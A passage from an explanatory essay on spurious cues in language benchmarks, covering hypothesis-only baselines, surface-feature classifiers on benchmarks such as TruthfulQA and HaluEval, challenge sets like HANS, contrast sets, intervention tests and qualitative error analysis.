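| JOCI | People labeled ready-made pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% | none given |
| ADD-1 | People labeled ready-made pairs | 85.3% | 85.3% | 92.2% |
| SICK | People labeled ready-made pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
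| MPE | People labeled ready-made pairs | 42.4% | 42.4% | 56.3% |
| SPR | Converted from another task | 86.6% | 65.4% | 80.6% |
| FN+ | Converted from another task | 61.1% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| DPR | Converted from another task | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

The classifier beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets, by the widest margin on SNLI. Paying people to write a sentence for each label is clearly likely to introduce cues, but generating sentences with a program can introduce them too. FN+ tests whether one word can replace another without changing a sentence's meaning, and a program made some of its sentences by swapping in bad substitutes. For example, "That is the way the system works" became "That is the way the system creations". A reader can guess from the bad grammar alone that such a sentence isn't entailed.

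The result for SPR is harder to interpret. The hypothesis-only classifier beat the best published system, which used both sentences. But one of the hypotheses is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and most people would accept that without reading a premise, since judges usually know what they dismiss. Poliak and colleagues distinguish such background knowledge, which may be a fair part of understanding language, from statistical irregularities in the data. Their accuracy figures don't show how much each contributed to the classifier's result.

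A score at the baseline is also weak evidence that a dataset is free of cues. On four of the datasets, the classifier gave the most frequent label every time. One was DPR, the dataset with the dogs, where hiding the premise removes almost no information. Most likely, the network had learned too little about dogs from a few thousand training sentences, and a current language model would probably do much better. Another was SICK, although Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and word overlap were highly predictive of SICK's labels.

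A hypothesis-only test cannot detect word overlap, because overlap is a relation between the premise and the hypothesis. For the same reason, it cannot detect that some entailments in SNLI take all their words from the caption. Partial-input tests can therefore mislead by missing cues that depend on the hidden part of the input, and they can also mislead by counting background knowledge as a cue.

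### Surface features in newer benchmarks

Most of those datasets are now old, and researchers seldom fine-tune models on them. But the benchmarks used for large language models have similar problems. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, examined 19 of them, covering subjects such as causal reasoning, moral judgment and law. They took features from the full text of each item and gave them to a classifier too simple to do the tasks, a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature it finds. The features were mostly counts of single words and adjacent word pairs, with measures of readability as an alternative. They trained the classifier on part of each benchmark, chose the best settings on a second part, and scored it on a third.

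Because the benchmarks had different numbers of options, they reported Cohen's kappa, which is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.2 means 60% accuracy and 0.6 means 80%. The classifier exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and 0.6 on two, a test about corporate lobbying and one about spatial relations. Language models did about as well on the predictable benchmarks as on the others, so the predictable ones were not simply easier. But some benchmarks were very small. Two had only 95 items to divide among the three parts, and in a test that small a kappa of 0.2 could easily be luck.

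Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used even less information. They studied TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions on which people often hold false beliefs. Its creators had already replaced the original multiple-choice format, because models could guess by methods such as picking the odd one out. The new version has 790 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Namjoo and colleagues hid the questions and reduced each answer to six numbers:

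- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how often it hedges
- how many words it has
- the average length of those words
- the share of its words that are distinct

A logistic regression on these numbers classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, against a chance level of 50%. The number of negations mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy to 62.5%, while removing any other single feature lowered it by less than a point.

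They then ran the same check on 13 other benchmarks and compared the results by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and TruthfulQA's was 0.715. The worst result was 0.973, for HaluEval QA, a test of whether a model can recognize made-up answers. The made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so length was nearly enough to tell them apart. HaluBench, a later benchmark, took 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval QA, and the AUC on those was 0.971. At the other end, PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, had an AUC of 0.509.

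A low AUC here rules out only cues that the six numbers can capture. SNLI's AUC was just 0.591, although classifiers that see only the hypothesis get about two-thirds of the examples right. Even on TruthfulQA, the answers contain much more information than the six numbers capture. Namjoo and colleagues cite another group that fine-tuned a small language model on the answers alone and reached 83%, though some of that may come from factual knowledge.

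Namjoo and colleagues also used their classifier to clean TruthfulQA. Their program removes the pair whose two answers differ most in the directions the classifier relies on, then retrains the classifier, repeating until the AUC is 0.53 or lower. It then puts back any pair that doesn't push the AUC above that limit. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy on them was 52.2%. Because the program removed pairs until the classifier performed poorly, the low accuracy isn't independent evidence that the set is clean. It does show that removing about two-fifths of the pairs can nearly eliminate the known cues.

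Both studies trained their classifiers on items from the benchmark being checked. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends this as a routine check before release for benchmarks with questions about images or video. Designers commonly test an existing model with the pictures hidden. This shows which questions the model can answer from general knowledge, but not which it could answer after learning the patterns in this particular test. The paper proposes training a classifier on everything except the pictures, using k-fold cross-validation. The designer divides the test set into, say, five parts, trains on four, scores the fifth, and rotates until every item has been scored by a classifier that didn't train on it. This gives a score for the whole benchmark and one for each question, so the designer knows which questions to look at.

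The method works equally well for text, and Namjoo and colleagues used it with five parts. They kept both answers to each question in the same part. Otherwise, the classifier could train on one answer and be tested on the other, and the score would no longer measure how well the patterns carry over to new questions.

### Asking a language model to guess

Balepur and colleagues took the other approach in BenchMarker, prompting strong models without training them on the benchmark. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the options from up to 1,000 items in each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model reasoned step by step, chose an answer, and then guessed the question. As with the soda can, a model may work out the question from the options. To exclude such cases, they counted an item as having a shortcut only if the majority answer was right and a language model judged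 that the guessed question didn't match the real one.

By this definition, the share of items with shortcuts ranged from 4% on two of the benchmarks to 23% on Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations. (The paper gives two figures for HellaSwag, 14% and 31%.) On TruthfulQA, the models chose the right answer without the question on 83% of items, but only 6% also met the extra condition and so counted as shortcuts.

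That 6% is probably too low. The models chose an answer before guessing the question, so a correct guess doesn't prove that they used the question to find the answer. TruthfulQA's options often restate the misconception, which makes the question easy to guess even for a model that chose its answer some other way. The judge, GPT-5, was also fallible, and agreed with human judgments on 82% of a validation sample. If it erred at the same rate on the TruthfulQA items the models had solved, about 15% of the benchmark would be in the wrong category, more than twice the share it flagged.

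For other benchmarks, the shortcut rate may be too high, because the definition doesn't exclude lucky guesses. In AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options each, the rate was 20%, which is what random guessing would give. A question guessed from five numbers would seldom match the real one, so nearly every lucky answer would count as a shortcut. For such benchmarks, the rate should be compared with chance before anyone concludes that the options contain cues.

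### Which associations are spurious?

All these methods find associations, but someone still has to decide which are spurious. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that no single feature in a language understanding task should carry any information about the label, so "all simple feature correlations are spurious". They accept that film reviews containing "amazing" are mostly favorable, but a competent reader knows that the word can be sarcastic or negated and wouldn't judge a review by it alone. The association reflects how reviewers tend to write, so it is useful for sorting reviews but misleading in a test of whether a machine understands them.

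Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that this treats very different associations alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with favorable labels in a set of restaurant reviews. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the review favorable, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" usually doesn't. Both words are informative about the label, but only "amazing" helps to determine it. The association with "pizza" would also disappear among reviewers who dislike pizza, whereas it is hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism.

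Eisenstein also showed how rarely text could meet Gardner and colleagues' standard. Suppose a fraction a of favorable reviews say something like "was delicious", and the rest say "wasn't disappointing". A fraction b of unfavorable reviews say "was disappointing", and the rest say "wasn't delicious". Negation is uninformative only if a = b, and the adjective is uninformative only if a = 1 − b. Both conditions hold only if a and b are each one half, which would require half of all favorable reviews to say the food "wasn't disappointing". Even then, adding or removing "not" would reverse the meaning of any one review, so in this artificial case "not" affects the label without being informative. A word like "pizza", on the other hand, can be informative without affecting the label.

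In a dataset about sentence structure, Gardner and colleagues found that when the verb "have" is followed by a noun and then a phrase with "of", the phrase almost always belongs to the noun. They make an exception for this pattern and don't call it an artifact, because English grammar allows hardly any alternative. So even on their account, deciding what is spurious takes some knowledge of the language as well as a significance test.

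Length in HaluEval QA is spurious by both standards, because it is informative there and padding an accurate answer doesn't make it false. The standards give different results for "not". Its association with the label in ARCT's training data is plainly spurious by Gardner and colleagues' standard, with a z of 8.5. By Eisenstein's, "not" is more like "amazing" than like "pizza", because removing it from "Other search engines do not redirect to Google" turns the correct warrant into the wrong one. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on informative features that can be changed without changing the label, which would exclude "not", the best-known cue in the field. He acknowledges that neither criterion separates negation from an ordinary adjective, and that singling out negation needs further justification.

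In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) call a feature necessary to the extent that changing it would change the label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it would produce the label whatever the context. A director's name in a film review is neither. "Not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, so a good model has to use it together with the rest of the sentence. They define a feature as spurious to the extent that it isn't sufficient. They concede that this makes almost every feature in language at least slightly spurious, which brings them close to Gardner and colleagues, but they don't conclude that a model should ignore such features.

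"Not" is the right word to identify, but that doesn't explain what is wrong with the dataset. The association arose because ARCT's workers wrote the wrong warrant first and then reversed it, often by adding "not". If they had written the correct warrant first, "not" might well have appeared more often in the wrong one, with the arguments and the skill being tested unchanged. Similarly, in natural language inference, negation goes with contradiction in text written by crowdworkers but not in text produced under more natural conditions, according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021). In both cases, the meaning of "not" is part of the task, and only its uneven distribution across the labels is spurious.

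The same reasoning applies to TruthfulQA, where Namjoo and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the importance of negation. The questions concern popular misconceptions, so a true answer often has to deny something, and negation is appropriate. But the association between negation and truth depends on the choice of questions. In a test about surprising facts that many people wrongly reject, the true answers would more often be affirmative, and a model that had learned to prefer denials would do badly.

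## Testing whether the model relies on the cues

A cue can be strong in a dataset and still make no difference to a particular model. Some MultiNLI items have "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, and the odds that they are contradictions are about ten times the odds for other items. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether BERT and RoBERTa used this pattern after training on MultiNLI, and found no sign that either did. To learn whether a model relies on a cue, a researcher has to look at the model's predictions as well as the labels.

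### Splitting the score by the direction of the cue

The easiest test is to sort the items by whether the cue points to the gold label or away from it, then calculate the model's accuracy on each group. This requires no new items or further runs of the model.

In an invented test of 1,000 items with two options each, 640 items have the cue in exactly one option. That option is right in 390 cases and wrong in 250, which is close to the proportions for "not" in the argument task (ARCT) as a whole. One model always picks the option with the cue and guesses on the other 360 items, so on average it gets 390 + 180 = 570 right, or 57%. A second model does not use the cue and has a 57% chance of being right on any item, so its average score is the same.

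| Items | Number | Model that follows the cue | Model with 57% skill throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue in the right option | 390 | 100% | 57% |
| Cue in the wrong option | 250 | 0% | 57% |
| Cue doesn't apply | 360 | 50% | 57% |
| All | 1,000 | 57% | 57% |

The two models also differ in their errors, although each makes 430. The first model's wrong answer contains the cue in 250 of its errors, or 58%. The expected figure for the second model is 25%, because the cue is in the wrong option in a quarter of all items. Anyone who notices the same word in many wrong answers needs the second figure for comparison, because some wrong answers would contain the word even if the model didn't rely on it.

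Real models fall between these two. Suppose a model follows the cue on a share r of the items where the cue applies, and answers the rest correctly with probability s, whichever way the cue points. Its accuracy is r + (1 − r)s when the cue points to the gold label and (1 − r)s when it points away. The difference is r, so a gap of 16 points between the groups suggests the model follows the cue on about 16% of these items.

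For a model that scores 57%, the standard error of this gap is about four points with groups of 390 and 250 items, so a gap under eight points could easily be luck. The test is much weaker for a rare cue. If the cue applied to only 40 items, split in the same proportion, the standard error would be about 16 points.

A larger problem is that one group may be easier than the other. Correct warrants containing "not" might belong to simpler arguments, in which case a model that ignored the word would still do better on that group. If people also do better on it, the gap is more likely due to difficulty than to the cue. A more reliable solution is to write items so that the two groups differ only in the direction of the cue, as Niven and Kao did for ARCT by negating the claims.

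### HANS, a challenge set for word overlap

The best-known challenge set for natural language inference is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They suspected that models judged entailment by comparing the words of the two sentences, and described three rules of thumb that a model might be using:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
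- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken string of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

McCoy and colleagues filled sentence templates with common words to produce 30,000 items. All three rules predict "entailment" on every item built for them, and that answer is correct exactly half the time. HANS is therefore already split by cue direction into two equal groups, and a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

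"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MultiNLI, where BERT scored about 84%. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the rule gave the right answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, they were mostly wrong and did far worse than guessing.

Ravuru and Srivastava recently trained new copies of BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI. On HANS, BERT averaged 52.4% and RoBERTa averaged 74.5%. Both were trained on the same items with the same cues, so the difference must come from the models, most likely from RoBERTa's much longer pretraining. This is a good reason not to infer a model's behavior from its training set alone.

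McCoy and colleagues also counted how often MultiNLI's training items support the rules. Complete overlap went with entailment in 2,158 items and with another label in 261, so the lexical overlap rule was right 89% of the time. BERT had little reason to abandon it. When they added items like those in HANS to the training set, BERT did much better. The original low score therefore shows what BERT had learned from MultiNLI, and leaves open what it could have learned from other data. (The improved score has its own problem, because a model that trains on templates may simply learn the templates.)

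### Editing one item at a time

HANS can only test rules that somebody already suspects, and its sentences are stilted. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues avoided both limits in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). For ten existing datasets, people who knew the task well made small changes to test items, usually altering the gold label. In SNLI, the caption "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". Changing "playing" to "watching" in the second sentence makes the right label neutral. A model that relied only on cues unaffected by the edit would give both versions the same answer and get one wrong, so the editors didn't need to know which cues it used.

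Models did clearly worse on the edited items. Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, puts the drops at 10–25%.

Gardner, Artzi and colleagues also reported consistency, the share of groups in which a model gets every version right. This measure should be compared with the consistency that randomly scattered errors would produce. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote easy questions in families of four related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly, but on average got all four right in 85.8% of families. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors falling at random, would get all four right in 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of families, so most of the drop can be explained without assuming that the models use a shortcut.

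Researchers can also make edits that shouldn't change the answer. Aluguvelly added slang such as "tbh" or "deadass" to the end of SNLI hypotheses, which doesn't affect whether they are true.

| Model | Original items | With slang added |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, fine-tuned | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 93.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 87.9% | 86.3% |

ELECTRA-small, which is much smaller than the other two networks, often labeled sentences with the additions as contradictions. For example, it labeled "boys play football deadass" a contradiction of a caption about two boys playing football. It made the same mistake on 14% of all entailments.

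The expressions Aluguvelly chose never occur in the training data, so the model can't have learned a spurious pattern linking them to contradiction. (One of them, "no cap", does contain the word "no", which may have acted as a cue.) The model probably couldn't interpret the expressions. A changed prediction shows only that the edit affected the model's output. To find out whether the model has learned a pattern from the benchmark, the researcher has to edit a feature that is associated with a label in the training data.

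### Finding cues and verifying them by intervention

Ravuru and Srivastava automated this whole sequence. A language model first reads training items without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might be cues. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any item, such as a test for negation in the hypothesis. A program then runs every pattern on 5,000 labeled items and keeps the patterns that are strongly associated with one label, if the association also holds in a held-out part of the data.

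The next step is a variant of the split described above. The program takes the items that contain the feature but have a gold label other than the feature's, and checks whether the model predicts the feature's label more often on them than on items without the feature. Features that pass go on to an intervention, in which GPT-4o rewrites items to remove the feature while preserving the relation between the two sentences. The line of code checks that the feature is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the relation is the same. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again.

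The researchers then compare the probability the tested model gives the feature's label before and after the edit. They count a feature as used if this probability falls by more than three points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

On MultiNLI, the first steps produced ten features, including three kinds of word overlap associated with entailment and negation associated with contradiction. BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa used six, in each of three training runs. Three features associated with contradiction affected BERT but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa. Neither model used the tenth feature, the combination of "always" and "never", despite its strong association with the label.

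Some of the smaller effects may not be real. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted edits by hand, and 94 had kept the gold label. In the other six, a model that understood the edited sentences perfectly would have changed its answer. If it did so with full confidence, those six edits alone could lower the average probability by up to six points, twice the threshold. GPT-4o also removed several features at once when they occurred together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each of them.

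Ravuru and Srivastava ran a control on film reviews, where the task is to decide whether a review is favorable. In the first steps they again found words strongly associated with one label, but when they intervened, they found that BERT depended on none of the 13 features they could test. They expected this, since words of praise are part of what the task measures. The result is limited evidence, because anyone who removes "amazing" from a review and has to keep it favorable will put in other praise. A model that only looked for words of praise would therefore pass this test, although it would misclassify a sarcastic review.

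The method also can't find cues that nobody could write as a short test on the text, such as topic or style. Partial-input tests are still useful for these cues because they don't require anyone to describe the cue.

### The dispute over partial-input scores

Partial-input tests don't support two conclusions that researchers have drawn from them. One is that a low score means the dataset has no spurious patterns. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber argued against this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), using artificial datasets that a model can solve by a trivial pattern when it sees the whole item.

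Suppose, as a simplified example, that every premise and every hypothesis ends in one of two nonsense words, and the label is "entailment" exactly when the two endings match. Each word occurs equally often under each label. A classifier given only the premise or only the hypothesis scores 50%, but one that compares the two endings scores 100% without using anything else in either sentence.

They then looked for patterns of this kind in SNLI. Earlier researchers had labeled some items "hard" because a classifier that saw only the hypothesis got them wrong. When Feng and colleagues also gave such a classifier a few trivial patterns from the premise, it solved 15% of those items. The hypothesis-only test had therefore missed many items that simple cues could solve.

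A high partial-input score also doesn't prove that a model relies on the cues. A hypothesis-only classifier shows only that a model could do well while ignoring the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger summarize their finding in the title of their 2022 paper, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They wrote 600 items with edited premises and checked whether RoBERTa would abandon the answer that the hypothesis alone suggested.

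The SNLI hypothesis about a woman who takes no money for her sticks contains the word "not", which suggests a contradiction. If the premise were edited to say that she was giving the sticks away, the right label would be entailment, but a model that relied on the "not" would still answer "contradiction". RoBERTa was able to take edited premises into account, although its training data was full of artifacts.

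BERT had failed nearly the same test on ARCT. The two results are compatible because SNLI has about 450 times as many training items as ARCT, and RoBERTa is the stronger model. Both studies determined whether the model relied on the cues by changing the complete item and observing its response. The partial-input score could not have predicted either outcome.

Researchers can also examine how reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, respond when part of an item is missing. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* tests 12 language models on three benchmarks, ranging from school science (ARC) to graduate subjects (SuperGPQA). Each model answered 1,000 items per benchmark, with and without the question visible, and with and without reasoning first. All the models beat chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly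 raised accuracy on complete items in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark (the paper's introduction gives 27), but in only 15 when the question was hidden.

On SuperGPQA, three of the models scored about as well without the question as with it when they answered directly, so their scores on complete items could have come from the options alone. When they reasoned first, the gap between the two scores widened noticeably. Running both versions takes little effort, and a small gap is a warning that the model may be relying on the options.

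One of the researchers then read 180 written traces from ARC and sorted them by strategy, and a second checked 20 of them and agreed on 93%. Some strategies were shallow, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In other traces the models recalled facts, crossed out options that were false in themselves, noticed what several options had in common, or guessed the question and answered it. Shallow strategies were more common in traces that ended in a wrong answer.

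One item asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the other things belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model picked the bottle. Replacing an option in this way is useful for confirming a suspected shortcut, because the question and the skill it tests stay the same.

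The evidence for the more legitimate strategies is weaker. On ARC, when a model guessed the question and chose the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. But a model that picks a wrong option and then invents a question to fit it is unlikely to produce the real question, which has a different answer. The gap would therefore be large even if the models always chose an option before making up the question.

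The traces are also only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer. They passed three checks, including one that the models mentioned cues the researchers had planted, such as duplicated options. But a model that reports an obvious planted cue may still leave out a subtle one it learned in training, so the paper seems right to treat the traces as "soft evidence".

### Do these findings go out of date?

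Most of the studies above tested models that few people now use. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman, the first author of the SNLI paper, argued that researchers who wanted to counter hype had begun to cite the failures of old systems as if they applied to current ones. He thought the field would lose credibility as a result, and with it the ability to warn people about real harms or prepare them for more capable systems. On ARCT, for example, anyone who still cited BERT's 53.3% on the balanced set in 2021 as the limit of language models was wrong by almost 30 points.

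In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) measured how quickly such claims go out of date. They retested 50 widely cited findings about large language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to the size of each effect. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
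|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

These percentages are not a good guide to benchmark shortcuts, because most of the expired findings are about things that models used to be unable to do, such as counting letters, doing arithmetic in other bases and citing works that exist. Among Queen and Zou's examples, the closest to a shortcut is that models used as judges prefer longer answers. That preference has weakened but not gone away, and the judges' tendency to prefer their own output has become stronger.

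Shortcuts may persist as models improve, even though inabilities disappear, because the spurious patterns stay in the benchmark and a better model may be better at finding them. *Test-Time Reasoners* reports that models now score higher than in earlier work when they see only the answer choices, without the question.

Queen and Zou's verdicts also describe an overall trend, so an effect they judge expired can still be strong in some current models. Researchers who want to know about a particular model still have to test it.

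The wording of a claim affects how quickly it goes out of date. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) gives the example "Large language models achieve 68%", which presents a result about one system at one time as a fact about a changing population of models. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post on Queen and Zou's work, Turner (2026) describes an April 2026 journal article that concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The statement that BERT failed on HANS after training on MultiNLI will stay true because it names the model and the data.

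For current models, the best evidence of shortcuts comes from a test of causal reasoning. CLadder is a program that generates yes-or-no questions about causes and effects, together with their answers. Since it can always produce new questions, no model can have memorized them. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that the questions still follow patterns. Many of them give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment and ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. A model can almost always answer these correctly by comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease", regardless of the other causal information in the question.

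A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many small decision trees, learned such patterns from surface features and scored 87% on CLadder, about as well as current language models. Using other features, Pacchiardi and colleagues had earlier counted CLadder among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts.

Clarke and colleagues then deleted the description of which variables affect which, along with the background conditions. The questions no longer had a definite answer, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted one or all of the probabilities instead, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. They argue that a model doing formal causal reasoning would have fallen to 50%.

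That is too strict. Someone who learns that 90% of treated patients recover, and nothing about the others, would sensibly guess that a smaller share of the others do. If the two probabilities were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, guessing this way would be right 75% of the time, and the models scored between 61% and 71%. Nobody can guess this way when all the numbers are missing. Everyday knowledge might then help with realistic questions, but not with those that CLadder writes in nonsense words. The deletions show convincingly that a high score on CLadder doesn't require formal causal reasoning, but they are weaker evidence about how the models answer complete questions.

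In an experiment that bears more directly on complete questions, they deleted one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from questions to GPT-5.2 and asked each version 100 times. The model always answered one question correctly until they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was almost always wrong. A sound method of causal reasoning would probably not depend on that word.

Clarke and colleagues also tested leading models on CounterBench, a similar benchmark from another group. All of them scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the language models' success on CLadder doesn't generalize. They may be right, but it is odd that several strong models score so close to chance on yes-or-no questions that a simple classifier can mostly answer. A fault in the prompt, or in the program that extracts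 the models' answers, could also produce these scores. To find out, someone would have to read the answers that the program marked wrong.

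## Reading the mismatches between gold labels and predictions

Odd scores like those on CounterBench are one reason to read the answers a model got wrong. In qualitative error analysis, people read individual predictions, judge what went wrong in each, and sort them into described categories. This is slow work, and someone who already has an accuracy score may ask what it adds. The usual argument has three premises:

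- An accuracy score doesn't show which items a model fails on.
- Models with equal accuracy can fail on different items.
- People who read errors find causes that nobody had thought to count.

All three are true, but only the last is really an argument for reading.

### Does the argument work?

Accuracy is an average, so nobody can recover the individual results from it. This is a reason to publish a model's prediction for each question, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to read them. If a spreadsheet lists the subject of each question, anyone can sort it and see, for example, that a model fails mostly on chemistry, without reading the individual answers.

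Some recent evidence supports the claim about equal accuracy. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared the answers of many language models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions in 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). On MMLU-Pro, models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. For the best models, which scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. Yang and Wang conclude that models with 70% accuracy differ in which questions they answer correctly.

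Their figures don't quite show that, because two models also disagree when they choose different wrong options on the same question. Suppose both models have accuracy a and they disagree on a share d of the questions. If exactly one of them is right on a share x, both are wrong on 1 − a − x/2. Even if they never choose the same wrong option, d is at most x + (1 − a − x/2), so x is at least 2(d − (1 − a)). With 70% accuracy and 38% disagreement, exactly one model is right on at least 16% of the questions. With 16% disagreement, the bound is negative, so the two models could have missed exactly the same questions. That is very unlikely in practice, so the models' failures almost certainly differ, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

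Yang and Wang use a simulation to show why such differences matter. In it, a researcher has an AI model search the notes of 10,000 patients for bad reactions to a new drug. The drug's true effect is 1.0 in log-odds.

| Simulated AI model | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes errors at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% of the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
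| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% of the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The last two models have almost the same accuracy, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. Both give worse estimates than the model that makes more than twice as many errors.

Yang and Wang then had eight language models score children's essays from a trial of a literacy program. The estimated effect of the program ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 when people scored the essays. In a study of Russian television news, two of the eight models reversed the original finding that officials were mentioned more often with good economic news than with bad. Some of this variation may come from differences in skill, since the lowest estimate in the literacy trial came from Olmo-3-7B, a small model.

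So models with the same accuracy can make errors that differ in important ways. But the researcher in the simulation could discover the bias without reading any errors, by having people check a sample of notes from each group of patients and comparing the error rates. Reading the errors is necessary when nobody knows which groups to compare.

Allaway (2026), in *Error Analysis, a.k.a. actually looking at our output*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, describes the analyses in a 2020 paper by Allaway and McKeown on stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text is for or against something. They began by reading the model's outputs. They labeled several types of error they noticed and scored the model on each. Later they suspected that stance and sentiment were related, looked at examples, and tested the patterns they noticed by swapping parts of the input. The other four analyses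 had different origins, including a question from a reviewer. The first analysis appears fifth in the published paper, so readers would not know that the work began with reading outputs.

This is one researcher's memory of one project, and reading errors doesn't always reveal a pattern. Habernal and colleagues read 50 errors on the argument task and found none, although their competition later exposed one. Still, researchers can only count the patterns they think to look for, and reading errors is a good way to come up with them.

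### Early examples from tagging and news

Researchers have often started reading the errors when accuracy stopped improving. Part-of-speech tagging means labeling each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. Dickinson's *An Investigation into Improving Part-of-Speech Tagging* reports that the best accuracy rose only from 96.63% in 1996 to 97.24% in 2003. Dickinson checked by hand the words that a tagger and the benchmark labeled differently, and found that errors in the benchmark had a "profound effect" on reported accuracy.

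In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, Manning (2011) asked how to eliminate the remaining errors. By then taggers labeled about 97.3% of words correctly but got every word right in only 56% of sentences, which is about what we would expect for 21-word sentences if errors were independent (0.973²¹ = 0.56). The accuracy score could not show where further gains would come from. After analyzing a sample of the errors, Manning concluded that better machine learning would bring little further improvement, and that the largest gains would come from better linguistics, meaning clearer and more consistent categories in the taggers' training data.

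In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Danqi Chen and colleagues (2016) read a random sample of 100 items, including those that models got right, and sorted them by what a reader would need to do to find the missing name. Each item in the CNN dataset consists of a news story and a one-sentence summary with a name removed, and the system has to supply the name.

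| Category | Items out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Recognize a paraphrase of one sentence | 41 |
| Use partial clues | 19 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 |
| Match the exact words | 13 |
| Faulty item, because a program had confused the people or things mentioned | 8 |
| Combine several sentences | 2 |

A benchmark meant to test comprehension of whole articles rarely required reading more than one sentence. Reading only the errors could not have revealed this, because models tend to get the easy items right.

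The 25 faulty, ambiguous or very hard items also affected how people interpreted later scores. *Natural Language Comprehension with the EpiReader* (2016) presented a system that scored 74.0%, and argued that this was close to human performance if a quarter of the items really were that bad. But the same paper also says that a good model might be right on an ambiguous item a third of the time instead of a tenth. A model that answered every sound item correctly would then score 83.3% instead of 77.5%, leaving considerable room for improvement over 74.0%.

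The estimate of a quarter is rough. With 25 items out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 34%, so the share of sound items could be from about 66% to 82%. EpiReader's score falls in the middle of that range.

### Reading right answers too

A successful shortcut shows up mainly in the right answers, so researchers should read a sample of those too.

Correct predictions also provide a basis for comparison. Suppose 15 of 60 misclassified film reviews are sarcastic. This suggests that sarcasm confuses the model only if sarcasm is less common among the correctly classified reviews. If 15 of 60 correctly classified reviews are sarcastic too, sarcasm is common in film reviews generally, and the model classifies sarcastic reviews as accurately as others.

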